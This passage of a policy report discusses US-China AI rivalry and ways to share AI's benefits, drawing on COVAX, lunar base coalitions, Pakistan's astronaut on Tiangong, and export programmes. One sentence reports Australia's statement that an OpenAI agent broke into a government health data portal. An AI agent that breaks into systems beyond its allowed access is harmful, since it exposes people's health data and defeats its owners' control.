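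The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected before the Shenzhen summit would be a form of safety help. Testing methods are more like the simple nuclear locks than the complex ones, since each country could run the tests on its own models. The main danger is that companies would release models faster because they had passed a test that both governments accepted, even if the test was poor.

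None of this is a slowdown. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. At the summit, Trump had also rejected global regulation of AI. If either government later wanted to negotiate a slowdown, its officials would already know their counterparts through the channel, but they would still have no way of seeing the other country's unreleased models.

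The channel also covers only the United States and China. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health data portal. A US-China agreement wouldn't require either country to warn Australia, though a country that builds no frontier AI of its own may have the most to gain from a warning.

### What pushes a race each way

| Form of cooperation | More likely to calm a race | More likely to speed it up |
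|---|---|---|
| Openness about progress | The rivals are far apart and not very hostile, or they have agreed to slow down and can respond quickly to cheating | The rivals are close, a small lead is likely to decide the race, and they have no agreement |
| Safety help | The receiver is already racing as fast as it can, or the help lets safety research keep up with AI | Fear of accidents was holding the receiver back, or the help also makes its AI more capable |
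| Mutual slowdown | Both sides think racing is very dangerous, each can soon see what the other is doing, and safety can catch up within a few years | One side thinks the risk is low, expects the other to cheat, or can hide its work long enough to build a lasting lead |

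## Who receives the benefits under each approach

Almost four in five people live outside the United States and China. An AI disaster could hurt them wherever it began, but what they gain from AI depends largely on what the leading countries decide to sell, give away or keep. Governments faced a similar choice in 2020, when they promised to share Covid-19 vaccines with the whole world.

### Vaccines for 190 countries

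COVAX, an international scheme to buy and distribute Covid-19 vaccines, began in April 2020, before any vaccine was ready. Many countries had missed out on vaccines during the swine flu pandemic of 2009, and the scheme's founders adopted the principle that "no one is safe until everyone is safe", according to the World Economic Forum (2024). By the end of 2020, 190 countries, rich and poor, had agreed to take part.

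Under COVAX, richer members would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for those of the 92 weakest economies. COVAX would spread its orders over several vaccines, so that no member depended on one that might fail. It would first give countries enough doses for about a fifth of their people. Its organisers wanted to coordinate every step from research and manufacturing to transport and storage, as Bizcommunity reports, but they didn't own any factories.

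COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion vaccine doses by the end of 2021. It delivered its billionth in January 2022 and had reached only 1.9 billion by the end of that year.

Rich governments joined COVAX but kept the right to buy vaccines directly from manufacturers, and many signed contracts in 2020, while COVAX was still raising money. Suppose a factory makes 100 million doses a month, and rich countries order 600 million before COVAX orders 300 million. If the factory fills the orders in turn, COVAX gets nothing for six months. If it divides the same monthly output in proportion to the orders, COVAX gets 33 million doses in the first month, and the rich countries wait nine months for their last dose instead of six.

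COVAX also relied heavily on one supplier, the Serum Institute of India. When infections surged in India in the spring of 2021, the Indian government held back most vaccine exports to supply its own people. India was a member of COVAX, but membership didn't oblige it to keep exporting.

A few rich countries, such as Britain and Canada, took some of COVAX's scarce early doses, so including them left fewer for poor countries. But a scheme for poor countries alone would not have had more factories. COVAX's lateness therefore reflects its lack of control over supply more than its open membership. A rule reserving part of every factory's output for COVAX could have given it that control, but would have been hard to agree on. A total ban on direct deals between countries and manufacturers might have backfired, because the early contracts helped pay for trials and factories, which increased the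 supply for everyone.

When COVAX closed in December 2023, 57% of people in the lower-income countries it supported had received two doses, compared with 67% worldwide, according to Gavi (2023), the vaccine alliance that helped run it. That gap is fairly small, but people in lower-income countries got their doses later, and a dose that arrives after a wave of infections saves fewer lives than one that arrives before it.

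Gavi estimates that COVAX prevented 2.7 million deaths in these countries. According to a Gavi study reported by Health Policy Watch, COVAX vaccines accounted for three-quarters of the deaths that vaccination prevented in low-income countries. Gavi was judging its own work, and its estimate depends on how many vaccines the countries would have obtained without COVAX. Even if the true number of deaths prevented is half as large, COVAX did a great deal of good.

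Health Policy Watch adds that COVAX could have saved more people with stable regional supplies. For Africa, that would have meant sharing manufacturing know-how as well as vaccines.

### Two groups on the Moon

The United States and China are each gathering partners for a base on the Moon.

The American group is based on the Artemis Accords, ten principles for civil activity in space. Signatories promise to share scientific data, help people in an emergency and avoid interfering with each other's work. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *Serbia, Mauritius Bring Artemis Accords to 70*, any government can sign, even one without a space programme, and the principles don't cover companies or military activity. Uzbekistan became the 77th signatory in October 2026 (NASA, 2026).

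In September, NASA (2026) invited every signatory to contribute instruments, small satellites and technology demonstrations to its planned Moon base. This is an opportunity for a country like Uzbekistan, whose students hope to launch the country's first small satellite by 2028. But a signatory still has to build something worth sending, and signing doesn't entitle it to a seat for an astronaut.

China and Russia lead the International Lunar Research Station, which has 16 member countries, including the two of them, and two member international organisations. Russia's main job is to supply a nuclear power plant, which it plans to send to the Moon in three launches between 2033 and 2035. Interfax's *К российско-китайскому проекту по созданию базы на Луне присоединились 14 стран* (2026) reports that the plant should also power foreign partners' equipment.

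The figures 77 and 16 are not directly comparable, because a country that signs the Accords accepts some rules, while a country that joins the lunar station joins a construction project. Any country can in principle sign the Accords, including China, but the American project is not open to everyone, because the Wolf Amendment would still stop NASA from working with China bilaterally.

Sources disagree about whether any country belongs to both the Accords and the lunar station. The American Institute of Physics says none does. But in 2024 a Russian space official named the United Arab Emirates and Türkiye as partners in the station. The Emirates helped found the Accords, and Türkiye signed them in August 2026 (NASA, 2026). The sources may define membership differently. For example, one might count an agreement with a university as membership for its country.

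Scientists have been able to work with both sides. AIP notes that the Chinese missions Chang'e-6 and Chang'e-7 include instruments from France, Italy, Sweden and Switzerland, which have all signed the Artemis Accords. Chang'e-6 has already flown, but bad weather kept Chang'e-7 from launching in 2026.

### The first foreigner on China's station

On 25 November 2026, Muhammad Zeeshan Ali, a fighter pilot from Pakistan, became the first foreign astronaut to enter Tiangong, about four years after the station became fully operational. Ali was due to stay for five to ten days, while Chinese astronauts usually stay for six months, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Shenzhou-24 docks at space station with Pakistani national*.

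Pakistan and China began exploring a joint spaceflight in 2019 and signed an agreement in February 2025. Chinese evaluators chose two pilots from about 19 Pakistani candidates and trained both, with one as a reserve. The two had to learn Chinese and practise emergencies in a replica of the space station.

Arab News' *The Pakistani fighter pilot who became China’s first foreign astronaut guest* reports that Pakistani universities and institutes proposed about 300 experiments, of which four were selected. One tests whether microalgae will grow in orbit, where they could provide food and oxygen on long missions. The other three will stay outside the station for about a year after Ali leaves, exposing quinoa seeds and new materials to space, including one material that should repair its own cracks.

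Scientists elsewhere have had a separate route to research in orbit. In 2019 the United Nations' space office and China chose nine experiments from institutions in 17 countries for Tiangong, China's space station.

Pakistan has received access to China's Tiangong space station, not the ability to build its own. That is still more than it got from the International Space Station, which people from more than 20 countries have visited since 2000. No Pakistani had reached orbit before China's invitation. China may have invited Pakistan mainly because the two are close allies, so the invitation is weak evidence that Tiangong will be open to everyone. But it does show that a country left out by the first supplier can benefit from a second one.

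### Are two suppliers better than one?

If the United States had kept China out of space altogether, Ali would probably not have flown. The same argument applies to AI, though it depends on certain conditions.

Suppose an AI system for hospitals is worth 10 to Egypt and costs a supplier 4 to provide. A single supplier can charge 9, which leaves Egypt with a gain of 1 and the supplier with a profit of 5. If a second supplier competes for the contract, the price might fall to 5. Egypt would then gain 5 and the winning supplier would gain 1. The total gain is 6 in both cases, but Egypt receives much more of it when suppliers compete.

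The second supplier also had to develop its own system. If that cost 2 for each customer, the world would be worse off by 2, although Egypt would be better off by 4. Competition can make up for this waste if it leads to better systems, or if lower prices bring in hospitals that couldn't have paid 9. So a second supplier clearly spreads the benefits more widely, but it could increase or reduce their total.

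The example also assumes that Egypt can change suppliers later. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, former American trade official Emily Weinstein warns of a "Huawei model on steroids", in which poorer countries come to rely on Chinese infrastructure that doesn't work with American systems. Ron Wright, who helped found an AI industry coalition, argues in Washington Examiner's *America won’t win the AI race by ceding markets* (2026) that such systems are hard to displace once developers have built tools around them and governments have bought them. His coalition represents companies that want to sell abroad, but his point applies equally to American systems, and a country that can't switch loses its strong bargaining position when it signs its first big contract.

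A supplier can also demand that its customer not buy from a rival. If Washington refused to sell chips to any country whose data centres used Huawei equipment, Egypt could accept only one of its two offers and would lose whatever the other supplier did better.

Governments outside the rivalry are trying to avoid that position. Zhang thinks most developing economies want enough freedom to deal with both powers. Turbov says ASEAN has managed this so far. It works on technical standards with the United States, discusses China's proposals for AI governance with Beijing, and builds infrastructure and skills with India. An Emirati minister told Axios that his country wanted "strategic autonomy" and hoped to achieve it by working with trusted partners.

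These countries gain from competition between the powers as long as it stays peaceful and neither power wins outright. They would also share the danger if the same competition led the powers to cut corners on safety.

### What the rest of the world has now

Epoch AI estimates that countries other than the United States and China host only about 18% of the world's AI computing power. That share includes Japan, the Gulf states and all of Europe, so the poorest countries have very little. They can rent computing power abroad, but a foreign company or government can then cut them off.

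Chinese open-weight models avoid part of this problem, because a company in Kenya that has downloaded one can keep using it whatever Beijing decides about later models. Weinstein says China can often also offer free or cheap infrastructure for running its models. Saif Khan, another former American official, expects much of the world to prefer Chinese open models to American frontier ones, at least on the margin.

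There is no good count of how many people in developing countries use downloadable AI models. Wright says that Chinese organisations had released more than 1,500 large language models by 2025, about 40% of the global total, but gives no source, and a model can be released without anyone using it. Download counts are not much better. One company may download a model once and serve a million people with it, while another downloads it a thousand times for automated tests. The developer usually can't see how copies are used on other people's computers.

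The United States promotes AI exports through the American AI Exports Program, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, cloud services, models, security and applications for particular countries, and the government can support the sales it favours with loans and guarantees. The packages must comply with American export controls. A stated aim of the order is to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries.

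In June 2026, 35 countries signed a Declaration on AI Opportunity as part of Pax Silica. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who announced it, called countries' attempts to build their own AI infrastructure "backward and counterproductive". He was in effect asking partners to rely on the United States.

After the US government put export controls on Anthropic's newest models, the European Union responded by stressing the need for digital independence. A customer that had built its hospital software on an American model would have good reason to worry about losing access to the next version. China's draft export rules create a similar worry about future Chinese models, so buying from both countries or keeping a downloaded model in reserve is sensible insurance.

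### What could the leaders share?

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) sort the ways of sharing AI's benefits into three groups: sharing the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and income. The options differ greatly in how dangerous they are and in whether the giver can reverse them.

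| What a leader shares | Main danger | Can the leader stop later? |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power over the cloud | Someone trains a harmful model with it | Yes |
| Chips | The same, with less chance of noticing | Only future deliveries |
| A model over the internet | Someone uses it for an attack | Yes |
| A model to download | Someone removes its safeguards | No, copies remain |
| Income | The recipient spends it on dangerous AI | Only future payments |

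Computing power has many uses. A university in Ghana could use cloud credits to adapt a model to a local language, run a medical tool or train a new model. Countries could also pool their computers, as European states pool money for physics research at CERN. Providers could check what kind of work users were doing and stop a training run that looked dangerous.

Computing power is much less useful without engineers, data and electricity. Only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there in 2022. A country that received 10,000 chips but couldn't keep the people who knew how to use them might end up renting the chips to foreigners.

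Countries with access to finished models don't have to pay to develop their own. Dennis and colleagues calculate that a year's subscription to ChatGPT at $20 a month, the price in January 2025, cost at least 20% of average annual income per person in low-income countries. Companies could charge less there, as Netflix does, though customers in rich countries might falsely claim to live there to get the lower price. Governments could instead subsidise particular uses, such as tools for farmers or clinics.

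Cheaper models wouldn't help people who can't get online. About a third of the world's population has no reliable internet access, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37% of people were online in 2023. Many people without access would benefit more from a nearby mobile phone mast than from a cheaper chatbot.

A model that anyone can download gives poor countries the most independence and the leader the least control. If testers later find that it can help terrorists make a biological weapon, the developer can't recall it. Access over the internet is safer because the developer can watch for misuse and block a user, but the developer can also block a whole country for political reasons.

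Sharing income spreads dangerous capability least directly. Companies could promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits, an idea called the Windfall Clause, or governments could tax the profits and increase foreign aid. But getting them to pay is difficult. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid.

Governments would also have to agree on how to divide the money. If 190 countries shared $10 billion equally, each would get about $53 million. That would be more than $5,000 per person in Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people, and less than 4 cents per person in India. If everyone in the world got an equal share instead, each person would get about $1.25.

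All three forms of sharing can make a race worse if they help more developers reach the frontier. Dennis and colleagues think the harm from misuse and racing could outweigh the benefits. They recommend starting with low-risk projects, such as internet infrastructure and tools for health or farming. These projects wouldn't give a poor country much influence over how AI develops.

A leader could also use sharing to coerce other countries, by threatening to withdraw it from any that voted against its wishes at the United Nations. But the power to withdraw also makes some kinds of sharing safe. A body with several governments on its board could keep that power and make it harder for any one of them to abuse, provided that the body controlled the computers or models it distributed.

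Dennis and colleagues suggest that if the United States became dominant, it might even share some benefits with its rivals to reassure them that it would respect their basic interests. By then, however, the rivals would have few ways to hold it to the offer.

### How much benefit, and for whom?

Exclusion could increase the total benefit if it gave the leading country time to prevent a disaster, since no amount of cheap software would make up for one. Otherwise it probably reduces the total, because the excluded country has to repeat work and other countries lose what it might have contributed. Exclusion would also spread the benefits less widely if it worked so well that countries like Egypt and Pakistan lost China as a second supplier.

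Including everyone seems most likely to spread the benefits widely, but COVAX had 190 members and still delivered vaccines late because others controlled the supply. WAICO and the United Nations' AI bodies have even less to distribute. An inclusive project that owned its own data centres could do much better. It is uncertain whether such a project would also produce more total benefit, because nobody has tried to build frontier AI that way.

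A club can spread benefits well if its rules require it. Intelsat's rules set the same prices for rich and poor customers, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised help with civilian nuclear technology. MacAskill's project would set aside 10% for all countries in good standing. This is a firmer commitment than a leader's general promise to share, though the members would decide which countries qualified. Members could also produce more by pooling their money and chips than by working separately.

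The evidence for these judgements is very uneven. For vaccines, there are counts of doses and estimates of lives saved. For space, there are lists of signatories, instruments and astronauts, but no common measure of how much the countries involved benefited. For AI, there are rough estimates of where the chips are, but much less evidence on who uses the models or how much they benefit. Counting the clinics, schools and farms in countries like Kenya that use American and Chinese models, and comparing how they did before and after adopting them, would give a better picture of how benefits spread than another count of signatories.
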